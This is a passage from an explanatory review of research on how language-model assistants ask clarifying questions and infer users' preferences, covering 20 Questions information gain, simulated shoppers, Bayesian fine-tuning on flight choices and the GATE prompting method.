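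Tsaknakis and colleagues found that a few turns are often enough. Conversations averaged six or more turns in only 23 of the 60 question-answering settings, and 20 of those involved two or three preferences. These averages count each failed conversation as ten turns. Without the failures, the average is between about two and five turns for every topic and number of preferences. Even in the hardest shopping setting, successful conversations took 4.9 turns on average, while two-thirds of conversations ran to the limit without success. More turns would probably have rescued few of those failed conversations.

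The test is easier for the assistant because the conversation ends as soon as one answer passes. The assistant has up to ten attempts and never has to decide whether it knows enough. Some answers may also have passed without help from the questions. Tsaknakis and colleagues don't report how often an answer written without questions would satisfy the user. In medical care, where GPT-4o-mini needed only 1.8 turns to satisfy one preference, a careful general answer may often have been enough.

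The judge is another source of uncertainty. Tsaknakis and colleagues had three Claude models check whether GPT-4o had followed its instructions as judge, and by majority vote they found that it had in 74% of conversations. GPT-4o-mini (41%) and Mistral-7B (11%) did much worse, but GPT-4o's rate still leaves many verdicts in doubt. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little, especially with only ten users per topic, though the gap between medical care and shopping is too large to dismiss on these grounds.

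### The Mumbai dialogue

In the restaurant conversation, the order of questions affected how many turns each model took to reach dietary needs. GPT-4o-mini changed the subject after each reply and reached them on turn 3, while Qwen2.5-7B mostly asked for more detail about the previous reply and reached them on turn 5.

Tsaknakis and colleagues describe Qwen2.5-7B as trapped in a narrow conversation. Preferences about a restaurant are largely separate from one another, so an assistant needs to cover the main subjects before it explores any of them in depth. If it learns a traveller's favourite region of India, it still knows little about their budget or whether they can eat nuts. Following up each reply is a good strategy in 20 Questions, because once the player knows the hidden object is an animal, every useful question is about animals.

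Mistral-7B's version of the conversation shows a different problem. On turn 4 it asked about dietary restrictions, gave spicy food as an example, and got the answer it needed. But the conversation went on to a fifth turn, in which the model asked for Punjabi dishes without spicy ingredients. The judge must have rejected the recommendations Mistral-7B wrote after learning the preference.

Tsaknakis and colleagues sort the failures in question answering into four types. In an elicitation error, the assistant never discovers a preference because its questions are generic, redundant or irrelevant. In a reinforcement error, it discovers a preference but neglects or contradicts it later in the conversation. In an omission error, the final answer ignores a preference the user has stated, and in a dilution error, the answer only partly follows it. Reinforcement and dilution errors were the most frequent,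 although the paper gives no counts. So in many failed conversations, the assistant seems to have asked a good enough question but made poor use of the reply.

### When users volunteer what they want

Tsaknakis and colleagues also repeated part of the summarisation task with an active user. The assistant showed a draft summary with each question, and the user could answer the question or comment on the draft. They tested GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku on three types of text, with three preferences per user.

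| Text | Model | Passive user | Active user |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 78% | 98% |
| News | GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 100% |
| Encyclopedia | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67% | 80% |
| Encyclopedia | GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 98% |
| Patents | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 80% | 96% |
| Patents | GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 100% |

Average success rose from 73% with passive users to 95% with active users, so the models could write suitable summaries once they had enough information. Conversations with both kinds of user ended at turn 4.8 on average. Passive users were usually satisfied after about three turns or not at all, while active users kept correcting the draft until it was right.

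The story about the dog shows why a draft helps. Few assistants would ask whether the reader wants equal attention given to the similar case in Florida, but a reader who sees a draft that leaves the case out can object. An active user also corrects mistakes in how the assistant applies a preference, so better information accounts for only part of the gain. Tsaknakis and colleagues consider this much engagement impractical in ordinary use, although many people may find it easier to comment on a draft than to answer an abstract question about style.

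### How much models learn per question in guessing games

In the 20 Questions task of Tsaknakis and colleagues, the hidden object is an animal, fruit, landmark, sport or type of weather. The four models found it 82% of the time when they knew which of these topics it belonged to, but only 40% of the time when they didn't. Success fell only from 85% to 79% for animals, because most models opened by asking something like whether the object was a living thing. For fruit, success fell from 81% to 28%. Twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish more than a million objects if each one halves the remaining possibilities, so the limit on questions was not the main difficulty.

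Several newer studies measure the information gain of each question, because success rates don't show which questions were wasted. *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira, 2026) tested whether open models could identify one of the world's 40 most populous cities. This requires log₂ 40 = 5.32 bits, so a player who halves the list with each question needs five or six questions, plus a turn to name the city.

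Qwen3-30B with reasoning gained 0.78 bits per question and finished in an average of 7.1 turns when given a list of the remaining cities at every turn, which is close to the best possible. Without the list, it gained 0.42 bits per question and took 14.9 turns. An assistant talking to a new user has no list of possible profiles either. What looks like poor questioning may therefore partly be difficulty thinking of the possibilities that a question should separate.

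Without the list, Qwen3-8B won 94% of games when it reasoned before each question and 8% when it didn't, but much of this gap may not come from the quality of its questions. The prompt told models to avoid questions that would reveal the specific target, yet the game ended only when they named the city. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B still gained an average of 4.95 of the 5.32 bits, which leaves between one and two cities. It had usually almost found the answer and apparently kept asking questions instead of naming the city. Those extra turns also lowered its average gain to 0.17 bits per question.

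Pedrozo and colleagues also examined the questions that models considered before choosing one. Without the list, Qwen3-30B considered 7.6 questions per turn and picked the most informative one 25% of the time, about twice as often as random choice would. The chosen questions gained 0.43 bits on average, and the best ones gained 0.88. This comparison is unfair to the model because it measures each question's gain after the fact, using the true city. If the answer is Tokyo, "Is it Tokyo?" gains 5.32 bits at the start of the game, but it is a poor opening question because the answer is no for the other 39 cities. The expected gain of a yes-or-no question cannot exceed 1 bit, yet with the list visible, Qwen3-30B's best candidates averaged 1.40. A fair test would compare expected gains. Software can estimate these and use them to select the question, as in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*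 (2025).

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures expected gain and includes newer models. The models play 20 Questions and can word their questions freely. The score for each question is its expected gain divided by the uncertainty that remains. The results below are for a set of animals, places, foods and objects, with GPT-5-mini answering the questions.

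| Model | Objects identified | Average share of uncertainty removed per question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 42% | 20% |
| Qwen3-30B (reasoning) | 28% | 17% |
| Qwen3-4B (reasoning) | 23% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17% | 16% |

A share of 20% isn't necessarily poor. With 405 equally likely candidates, a question that splits them evenly removes only 12% of the uncertainty, while with four candidates it removes half. A good player's share should therefore rise towards the end of the game. But Huang and colleagues found that models made most of their progress in the early turns, with broad questions about categories, then slowed when they had to distinguish similar candidates.

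Late questions were also harder to answer. The player who knows the object may reply "pass" when neither yes nor no is right, for example when asked whether a Christmas tree is a living thing. For most models, as the game went on, questions would get a pass for a growing share of the remaining candidates. In one failed game, Qwen3-4B kept asking about an object's material and origin, got a series of passes and drifted towards the wrong answer. In another, it learned that the target was something like a bear but went back to candidates that didn't fit. In a third, the target could be recognised only by its function, but the model kept asking about materials and chemistry.

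To check their measure, Huang and colleagues had a graduate-level annotator choose the better of two questions in 200 game positions, and the annotator agreed with the measure 76.5% of the time. Still, GPT-5 identified considerably more objects than GPT-5-mini with about equally informative questions, so some of the difference must come from how well each model used the replies.

Those games use yes-or-no questions, while most clarifying questions are open. *GuessingGame* (2025) estimates the information gain of open questions by tracking a belief about the hidden object. A one-standard-deviation increase in gain was associated with a 43% shorter expected game. Open questions can differ in value as much as closed ones, and inviting a long reply doesn't by itself make a question informative.

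### One question at a time, and in what order

An assistant can plan several questions in advance or choose each one after reading the last reply. Huang and colleagues tested both approaches with logic puzzles, in which a model has rules and some facts about a person and must find out whether another statement about that person is true. When the models had to name all the missing facts at once, no model chose exactly the right set in more than 40% of puzzles with two missing facts, or in more than 20% of puzzles with three. Telling the models how many facts were missing helped only a little.

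Some models did much better when they could ask one question at a time. In puzzles with three missing facts, GPT-5 asked an average of 4.7 questions and obtained enough information 95.5% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 3.2 and did so only 38% of the time. Models often obtained more of what they needed when they spread the same number of questions over several turns. Asking every question in one message saves the user some back-and-forth, but the assistant can't use the first reply to improve the second question.

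A poor first question often did little harm if the second was useful. In those conversations, 12 of 14 models got enough information almost as often as when the first question was useful, with a difference of at most five percentage points.

The order of questions matters when one answer determines whether another question is relevant. In medical cases based on published diagnostic pathways, the next examination for pelvic pain depends on whether the pain is acute or chronic. When GPT-5-mini asked everything it needed in cases with three missing facts, it chose the right recommendation 82% of the time if it followed the pathway's order and 62% if it didn't. Order may not explain the whole difference, because the model may have understood the cases better when it got the order right. Preferences can have a similar structure. For example, it makes sense to ask whether a gift is for a child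 or an adult before asking about colour.

### Users who don't yet know what they want

In all of these tests, the user starts with a fixed answer to reveal. Saracay and colleagues object that people often form their preferences during the conversation, as they learn what the options are. If so, an assistant that only asks questions can't succeed, however well it chooses them.

They base this on a theory from economics that distinguishes product features by what a shopper needs in order to judge them. Shoppers can usually state a price limit when asked. But they may need to see some sweaters to know which neckline they like, and they may need an explanation to choose between fabrics such as viscose and lyocell.

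In a study with 25 people shopping for an imaginary sweater, every participant asked for examples or an explanation for at least one of ten features. Participants stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% after an explanation. These figures may be somewhat high, because the study counted any written preference, even one made up on the spot to complete the task. The need for help also varied between people, and gender was the only feature that all 25 treated the same way.

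The benchmark built on this idea, CoShop, has 300 simulated shoppers based on real customers' histories with clothes, films and books. Each shopper has a target item that the real customer bought or rated highly, but at first knows only a few of their own preferences. For clothes, the average shopper starts out knowing about 4 of 37 preferences. A question adds a preference only if the shopper could have stated it unaided. Other preferences require an example or an explanation. After up to five turns, the assistant searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper chooses one using only the preferences formed so far, and the conversation succeeds if the chosen item is the target.

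Saracay and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-5.2 scored highest on clothes, with 56%, and GPT-4.1-mini scored highest on films, with 46%, and on books, with 20%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when it had the full list of preferences, but only 27.6% of the time through conversation, so searching wasn't the main difficulty for the stronger models. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% when every preference could be obtained with a plain question, and 27.7% when shoppers sometimes needed examples or explanations.

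No model volunteered explanations of technical features, even though the prompt summarised the theory and described the features that need explaining. The models showed examples, but often described them badly. In 35% of GPT-4.1-mini's conversations, the shopper asked for more detail about an item and the model repeated features they had already discussed. GPT-5.2 did this in only 3% of conversations, but in 20% of its questions it asked shoppers to confirm something they had clearly said. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented items that weren't in the catalogue in 47% of conversations, and GPT-OSS-120B did so in 31%.

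When Saracay and colleagues replaced the models' descriptions of the examples with complete lists of each item's features, GPT-4.1-mini's average score rose from 36% to 46%, and GPT-OSS-120B's from 19% to about 30%. The models still asked their own questions, so the improvement came from what the shoppers learned from the lists. But a real shopper would probably not read dozens of features for every sweater, so a usable assistant would have to select the few most likely to matter.

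CoShop probably overstates how often people need this kind of help. It uses each customer's past purchases, not anything the customer said, to infer what the simulated shopper can state unaided. As a result, all 100 clothes shoppers need to see an example before they know whether they want a waterproof garment or one with sequins, although most people could say immediately. This conflicts with the study of real shoppers, where people differed on nearly every feature. The model that identified the subject of each question was right only 74% of the time, so some good questions may have received no credit. Only the exact target counts as a success, although a real customer might be equally happy with a similar sweater. On the other hand, simulated shoppers form a preference after a single example or explanation and never change their minds, which makes them easier to help than many people.

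An assistant can misunderstand even a confident answer. Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *Let Me Clarify*, study "soft" attributes, which people can reasonably interpret in several ways. For example, a reader who asks for original essays may mean new ideas, an unusual style or an unconventional structure. If these three meanings are equally likely, an assistant that records "originality: high" and moves on to the next question still has log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, of uncertainty about which one the reader meant.

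Holter and colleagues define softness as the diversity of valid interpretations that a description allows. In a preliminary study, people largely agreed on which descriptions were softer, and they interpreted the softer ones in more ways. Clarification changed their judgements systematically. Softness can therefore help an assistant decide which replies to follow up. For example, it usually needs to ask a second question when a user says "interesting", but not when they say "under 500 words".

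Users often can't explain what they mean by "interesting" until they see how someone else has interpreted it, so asking them to define it may not help. Two people may both ask for interesting articles about tennis, one because they follow the professional tour and the other because they want to improve their technique. Showing them an article of each kind would show which one each person wants in one turn. Attrify, the system that Holter and colleagues built, suggests interpretations based on the texts the user is sorting. It then turns the chosen interpretation into a small program that scores every text, so the user can check the scores and correct the definition.

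## Predicting the user's reward from the answers

A good question helps only if the assistant can work out from the reply what the user will like. Most of the tests described so far don't separate this skill from asking good questions, because a model that asks poor questions also gets poor evidence. Researchers can test it separately by showing a model what a user chose on several occasions and asking it to predict the next choice. Because the model asks no questions, any failure must come from how it interprets or applies the evidence.

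### How an ideal predictor learns

Most of this work assumes a linear reward, a weighted sum of an option's features. It works like the score in *PrefDisco*, except that weights can be negative:

reward = weight₁ × feature₁ + weight₂ × feature₂ + …

Suppose price and duration each run from 0 to 1, and a traveller puts a weight of −1 on price and −0.5 on duration. A cheap, slow flight with a price of 0.2 and a duration of 0.9 scores −0.2 − 0.45 = −0.65. An expensive, fast one with a price of 0.9 and a duration of 0.1 scores −0.9 − 0.05 = −0.95, so the traveller prefers the cheap flight. With the weights swapped, the cheap flight scores −1.0 and the fast one −0.55, so the traveller prefers the fast flight.

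A predictor has to work backwards from the choice to the weights, so it needs a rule that links the two. A common one is that people choose better options more often, without always choosing the best:

P(option) ∝ exp(reward)

With two options, this means that a user picks the one that scores 1 point higher 73% of the time.

Now suppose a user cares about either price or speed, and the predictor starts with equal odds. In each round the user chooses between a cheap flight and a fast one, and the flight that suits them scores 1 point higher. A user who cares about price picks the cheap flight 73% of the time, and one who cares about speed picks it 27% of the time. Each choice of the cheap flight therefore multiplies the odds in favour of price by the ratio of these probabilities, which is e, or about 2.72. The predictor's probability that the user cares about price rises from 50% to 73% after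 one such choice, 88% after two and 95% after three.

The belief rises this quickly only if the choices all agree. Under the same rule, a user who cares about price picks the cheap flight three times in a row only 39% of the time, and each choice of the fast flight cancels out one choice of the cheap flight. On average, an ideal predictor identifies the right type 73% of the time after one choice, 82% after three and 88% after five. A model's accuracy therefore means little unless it is compared with an ideal predictor's accuracy given the same choices.

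### Booking flights for simulated travellers

The most detailed test of this kind is based on FlightPref, a flight-booking game described in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022). Crowd workers played in pairs. One played a traveller with hidden weights on eight features, such as airline and price, and described in their own words which of three flights they wanted. The other player booked it. In later rounds, the second player could guess from what they had learned or ask for another description. They gained points for a correct guess and lost points for a wrong one. The researchers collected 2,568 descriptions from 813 games.

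Lin and colleagues used the wording of a request as evidence about the user's preferences. If the best option is an expensive JetBlue flight and the traveller asks for "the JetBlue flight", they have probably revealed a preference for the airline and not for high prices. A model that used this evidence was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than models that used the words only to identify a flight.

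*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) keeps the three flights and the linear reward but removes the traveller's descriptions. Each flight has a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price. A simulated traveller puts a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 on each feature and always takes the flight with the highest reward. This gives 5⁴ − 1 = 624 travellers, excluding the one who is indifferent to every feature. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the traveller prefers. After every round, the researchers test the assistant on 100 new sets of three flights without telling it the answers.

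The ideal predictor starts with all 624 profiles equally likely. Because these travellers never make mistakes, it can discard every profile that would have led to a different choice. It then averages the weights of the remaining profiles and recommends the flight that scores highest.

Even this predictor can't identify every traveller's preferences after five rounds. Of the 624 travellers, 80 have exactly double the weights of another traveller and so make the same choices, which leaves 544 distinct kinds. Five choices among three flights have only 3⁵ = 243 possible outcomes, too few to distinguish all 544 kinds.

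The table shows how often each predictor chose the right flight. Random guessing would score 33%.

| Predictor | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
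| Ideal predictor | 58% | 81% |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that models often stop improving after a single round. This fits five of the eight, which gained three points or less over the next four rounds. Llama 3.3 70B gained 13 points, but it needed five rounds to reach the accuracy the ideal predictor reached after one. The task is hard for people too. The 720 participants who played the assistant gained only eight points.

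All eight models date from 2024 or early 2025, and none had been trained to reason at length before answering. Asking Gemma 2 9B to think step by step raised its final accuracy only from 37% to 39%, but Qiu and colleagues leave open how newer reasoning models would perform.

The small models learned more in an online shopping version of the task, where the options were real products with written descriptions. Over five rounds, Gemma 2 9B rose from 46% to 54% and Llama 3.1 8B from 50% to 59%, although Qwen 2.5 7B hardly improved. The shopper wants particular attributes, such as a machine-washable shirt in a certain size. Noticing a phrase that recurs in the chosen products may be easier for a model than inferring how a traveller trades price against duration. If so, the flight results probably understate how well models learn from replies in a conversation, where a user can say that price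 matters most.

### Longer histories

More evidence doesn't necessarily help a prompted model. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy stayed at 37% when Qiu and colleagues gave it 30 rounds instead of five.

*Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (Kim, Kovach and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models from 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.1) with up to 125 past choices. In each round, a simulated customer has $100 to spend on two assets whose prices vary, and a coin toss decides which one pays out. Spending everything on the cheaper asset gives the highest average return, while buying equal amounts of both guarantees the same payout either way.

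Two numbers describe each customer's taste. Risk aversion, ρ, determines how quickly extra money loses its value to the customer. Disappointment aversion, β, changes how much the worse of the two outcomes counts:

weight of the worse outcome = (1 + β) / (2 + β)

At β = 0 the two outcomes count equally. At β = 0.9 the worse outcome has 66% of the weight, and when β is negative the better outcome counts more. Each model saw a table of the customer's past choices, then recommended purchases at 25 new pairs of prices.

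For a typical customer, with β = 0.1 and ρ = 0.45, GPT-5's recommendations differed from the best ones by less than 5% on average after five choices, and were no better after 125.

To compare customers, Kim and colleagues divided the error after 125 choices by the error after five. For GPT-5 this ratio was close to 1 for most types of customer, so 120 more choices made little difference. The main exception was customers who gave almost all the weight to the better outcome. Gemini 2.5 often did worse with the longer history and improved most consistently for customers with very high disappointment aversion. Claude Opus 4.1 improved for most types. Three standard statistical methods, including one that copies the most similar past choices, improved for every type, so the longer histories contained useful information that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 mostly failed to use.

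The ratio doesn't show how good the recommendations were after five choices. GPT-5 had little left to learn about the typical customer, so a ratio near 1 for that customer isn't a failure. A method that starts badly also has more room to improve, so Claude's lower ratios don't show that its final recommendations were better than GPT-5's.

Kim and colleagues also estimated the values of ρ and β that best explain each model's recommendations. With more choices, GPT-5's recommendations moved closer to the typical customer's risk aversion, but the estimate of β stayed at about zero, as if both outcomes counted equally. Claude's recommendations came closer to both values for most types of customer. The results for Claude contradict one statement in the paper, that language models systematically fail to learn disappointment aversion.

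### Not updating, and updating wrongly

A model's accuracy can stay flat because the model ignores the choices, draws the wrong conclusion from them, or draws the right conclusion but doesn't apply it. These problems have different remedies, so the evidence for each is worth examining.

Gemma 2 9B often seems to ignore the traveller's choices. In one example from Qiu and colleagues, the traveller's tastes were far from the model's initial assumptions. The ideal predictor also began badly but approached the right profile after a few rounds, while Gemma kept giving high probability to profiles that the choices had already ruled out. Gemma also did no better when the choices were more informative. A choice between flights that differ only in price, for example, is direct evidence about price, while a choice between flights that differ in every feature is harder to interpret.

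A model that ignores the choices has to rely on its assumptions about people in general. Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026), two members of the same team, write in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* that models often fall back on simple heuristics, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. This fits Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose stated beliefs before it saw any choices leaned towards cheaper, shorter and earlier flights. It fits Gemma less well, because Gemma's stated beliefs were mostly that the traveller had no preference, apart from a moderate one for fewer stops.

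GPT-5 sometimes updates wrongly from a user's choices. In one case from Kim and colleagues, it saw a single past choice, in which a customer spent almost everything on asset A at $1.94 per unit rather than on asset B at $6.77. GPT-5 then recommended putting nearly the whole budget into A even at prices where A was much more expensive than B. The obvious explanation for the customer's choice was that A was cheaper, but GPT-5 made recommendations as if the customer liked A itself.

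GPT-5 made a different mistake when it had more evidence, 125 choices by a customer whose risk aversion was 0.2 and whose disappointment aversion was 0.1. It recommended buying roughly equal amounts of the two assets at almost any price. This customer buys equal amounts only when the two prices are within 10% of each other, and buys about 20 times as many units of the cheaper asset when the other costs twice as much. GPT-5 had apparently settled on standard cautious advice, although many of the customer's choices contradicted it.

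An assistant could catch some of these mistakes by testing each inferred preference against the user's past choices. One round in which asset A was expensive and the customer bought B is enough to reject the idea that the customer likes A. The same test would have removed the profiles that Gemma kept. But people sometimes choose carelessly, and a strict test would permanently discard the correct profile after one such choice. Under the exponential rule, an unexpected choice makes a profile less likely without ruling it out.

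### Inferring a preference without using it

Qiu and colleagues tested whether models had learned more than their recommendations showed. After the last round, the simulated traveller asked the model questions such as "on a scale of 1 to 5, what is my preference for price?" The researchers converted the answers into weights and used a separate program to calculate the best flight. They did the same with the human participants' answers. The table compares the accuracy of the calculated flights with that of the flights the models and people picked themselves.

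| Predictor | Own pick | Calculated from stated beliefs | How often the two agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51% | 57% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 42% | 50% | 44% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 48% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 47% | 32% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 34% | 21% |
| People | 47% | 45% | 42% |

Four of the five models stated beliefs that would have produced better recommendations than the ones they made. Despite its 37%, Gemma therefore learned a little about the traveller that its recommendations didn't reflect. The level of agreement is also low, given that two random choices of flight would agree 33% of the time.

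In a second experiment, Qiu and colleagues gave Gemma 2 9B the ideal predictor's beliefs about the traveller in words, so it did not have to infer the preferences itself. Its accuracy was 38%, compared with 37% without them. When they instead calculated the flight from the beliefs Gemma stated, supplying the ideal predictor's beliefs raised accuracy from 48% to 62%, so Gemma had taken in some of the information. Qiu and colleagues concede that there may be better ways to present the preferences, but a chat assistant that stores a summary of its user's tastes and adds it to the prompt also relies on the model to apply preferences described in words.

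They also trained a copy of Gemma to state the traveller's preferences correctly, without training it to recommend flights. The flight calculated from its stated beliefs was correct 79% of the time, almost the same as the ideal predictor's 81%. The flight it picked itself was correct only 55% of the time. The training had improved its own recommendations, but by much less than its stated beliefs would have allowed.

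The same pattern may explain part of what Tsaknakis and colleagues saw in conversation, where models often discovered a preference and then neglected it or followed it only partly.

For prompted models on the flight task, though, poor beliefs seem to be the larger problem. Gemini 1.5 Pro's own picks were 30 percentage points less accurate than the ideal predictor's. Using its stated beliefs properly would have recovered six of those points, and the other 24 were lost because the beliefs were wrong or incomplete. For Gemma 2 9B, proper use would have recovered 11 of 44 points. This split is only approximate because it assumes that a model's stated beliefs reflect what it has learned, which isn't always true. After Qwen 2.5 7B was trained on the flight task, its own picks were right 68% of the time, but its stated beliefs led to the right flight only 36% of the time.

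### Training on an ideal predictor's guesses

Qiu and colleagues then retrained two sets of copies of the three smallest models. The first set learned from conversations in which the assistant always recommended the flight the traveller wanted. The second set learned from conversations in which the assistant was the ideal predictor, whose recommendations were wrong about 40% of the time because it was still learning about the traveller. Training each copy on 6,240 conversations took about an hour on four graphics processors.

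The table gives each model's accuracy after five rounds. The hotel and shopping tasks did not appear in the training.

| Task | Model | Prompted | Trained on the right answers | Trained on the ideal predictor's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Flights | Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Flights | Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |
| Hotels | Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 53% | 66% |
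| Hotels | Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 56% | 65% |
| Hotels | Qwen 2.5 7B | 36% | 48% | 59% |
| Shopping | Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 61% | 73% |
| Shopping | Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 63% | 70% |
| Shopping | Qwen 2.5 7B | 43% | 66% | 69% |

Training on the guesses worked better than training on the right answers in every case. It also changed how the models learned during a conversation. The retrained Gemma improved from 57% after one round to 76% after five, while the prompted version didn't improve at all. Small models had therefore been capable of the task but lacked the right training.

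A model learns more from wrong recommendations than from correct ones, probably because a traveller's choice in an early round depends on preferences that nobody could yet infer from the conversation. A model that trains on the correct choice has to produce an answer that its evidence doesn't support. By contrast, the ideal predictor's guess after the first round follows from the choices already made, so the model can learn to infer the guess from those choices.

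To test whether any errors would work, Qiu and colleagues replaced 40% of the right answers with random wrong ones. Gemma trained on these answers reached only 45% accuracy. The researchers also varied the ideal predictor's starting assumptions, which had treated all traveller profiles as equally likely. Gemma's final accuracy was 71% when the predictor started with Gemma's own assumptions about travellers, and 66% when it started with the opposite assumptions. Both are below the original 76% but far above the prompted model's 37%, so the training doesn't depend on the predictor starting with accurate assumptions about the population.

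The gains in shopping matter most in practice, because nobody can easily list every profile a shopper might have and build an ideal predictor for them. Training directly on shopping conversations still worked better, with final accuracies of 81% to 84%. These figures are all for models with seven to nine billion parameters, and Qiu and colleagues did not retrain larger ones.

### Inside the retrained models

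*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, October 2026) is a re-analysis that examines why the two kinds of training gave different results. It concentrates on the prompted and retrained versions of Gemma 2 9B. The version trained on guesses made the same recommendation as the ideal predictor 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on right answers. These figures measure agreement with a predictor that is itself sometimes wrong, so they aren't comparable with the accuracies above. When the version trained on guesses disagreed with the ideal predictor, it usually favoured the predictor's second choice over its last.

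Tsvilodub and colleagues then used linear probes to look for beliefs about the traveller inside the models. These probes are simple formulas that estimate a quantity from the numbers a model computes at each layer. In both retrained versions, probes on the middle layers recovered much of the ideal predictor's beliefs, and they were more accurate for the version trained on guesses. The probes found no such beliefs in the prompted version. This fits the view that prompted models mainly fail to update. But the probes were applied at particular points in a recommendation, so they may have missed information that Gemma computes only when asked about the traveller's preferences.

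The next test replaced the ideal predictor's own beliefs with the recovered ones in its calculation. For the version trained on guesses, agreement with the ideal predictor rose from 84% to 86%, so this version was already using almost everything the probes could find. For the version trained on right answers, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, so it had learned more about the traveller than its recommendations showed. Its beliefs were still worse than those of the other version, which gave 86%.

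A probe can also pick up information that a model doesn't use in its decisions. To check for this, Tsvilodub and colleagues overwrote part of each model's internal state with the typical state for a particular preference, such as one for low prices. They then tested whether the recommendation changed when it should and stayed the same otherwise. The recommendation responded correctly 77% of the time in the version trained on guesses, but only 52% of the time, close to chance, in the version trained on right answers. Giving the second version the first version's beliefs raised its score only to 61%.

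From this, Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that training on right answers produces weaker beliefs and a weaker connection between those beliefs and the recommendation. The evidence for the weaker connection is less secure. Editing a single layer and position had no effect, so they had to change eight layers across more than 30 word fragments at once, and such a broad edit could work better on one version than the other. The version trained on right answers must also use the traveller's choices somehow, or it couldn't agree with the ideal predictor 69% of the time.

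### Real travellers

Simulated travellers' preferences are unusually hard to guess in advance, because a preference for expensive flights is as common among them as one for cheap flights. They are also unusually easy to learn from the travellers' choices, because the travellers never choose a flight that doesn't suit them. Qiu and colleagues therefore recruited 500 people, who rated how much each feature of a flight mattered to them and then chose from five sets of three flights.

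Prompted models did well with these travellers from the start because most people want similar things, such as a low price. They didn't improve as they saw more choices. The retrained models did improve, but not all of them ended up more accurate than the prompted ones, whose guesses about people in general were already quite good.

After several rounds, every predictor was less accurate with people than with simulated travellers, because people's choices often conflicted with their stated preferences. This reduced the ideal predictor's accuracy the most, because it assumes that travellers never make mistakes and one careless choice can make it rule out the right profile. The models trained on its guesses were more accurate with real people than it was. In a separate test with simulated travellers, the retrained Gemma did better than the ideal predictor when between 10% and 60% of flight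 choices were wrong. A predictor that used the exponential rule would be a fairer standard for real people, and it might well beat both the retrained Gemma and the ideal predictor.

The model trained on guesses was much more accurate than the prompted one for people whose choices were fully consistent with their stated preferences. Learning is also more valuable when a user's tastes are unusual. Prompted Gemma's accuracy fell as simulated travellers' preferences moved further from its starting assumptions, and training on the ideal predictor's guesses removed this effect.

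## Prompting a chat model to elicit preferences

Someone who can't retrain a chat model or connect it to other software can still change its instructions. A prompt can specify what kind of questions to ask, how many, in what order and when to stop. Many published prompts contain such rules, but few experiments change only one rule at a time, so it is often unclear which lines made a successful prompt work.

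### GATE

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach as generative active task elicitation, or GATE. It requires no training. One prompt instructs the model to write the most informative next question, given the conversation so far. Another gives the model the finished transcript and asks how likely the user is to say yes to a new item.

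They compared three formats. In the first, the model asks an open question, such as which hobbies a person enjoys and why. In the second, it asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether the person likes reading about health. In the third, it makes up an example, such as an article on fusion cuisine, and the person says whether they would read it. Participants could type replies of any length in all three formats.

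The model was the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Each of the 388 participants worked in one of three domains: which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. Each combination of domain and method had about 20 to 30 people. Participants answered questions for five minutes and then judged a set of test items, while GPT-4 predicted their judgements from the transcript.

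The score for each prediction is the probability that GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer. If it gives an 80% chance that someone would read an article, it scores 0.8 if they would and 0.2 if they wouldn't. Li, Tamkin and colleagues calculated how much the average score had improved after each minute of questioning, then measured the area under that curve. Suppose two formats end with a gain of 0.1 after five minutes. If one improves steadily and the other reaches 0.1 after the first minute and stays there, their areas are 0.25 and 0.45, so the faster one scores almost twice as high.

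All three formats beat predictions made with no information about the person, although for email addresses only the invented examples did so by a statistically significant margin. The study also compared the formats with prompts written by 86 participants, who spent up to five minutes describing their preferences instead of answering questions. Yes-or-no questions beat these prompts in all three domains, though the study was too small to establish the difference for the bread question. Across all formats, Li, Tamkin and colleagues report that GATE was ahead in seven of ten settings by area and six of ten by final gain. At least the total seems to be a slip, since three formats in three domains make only nine settings.

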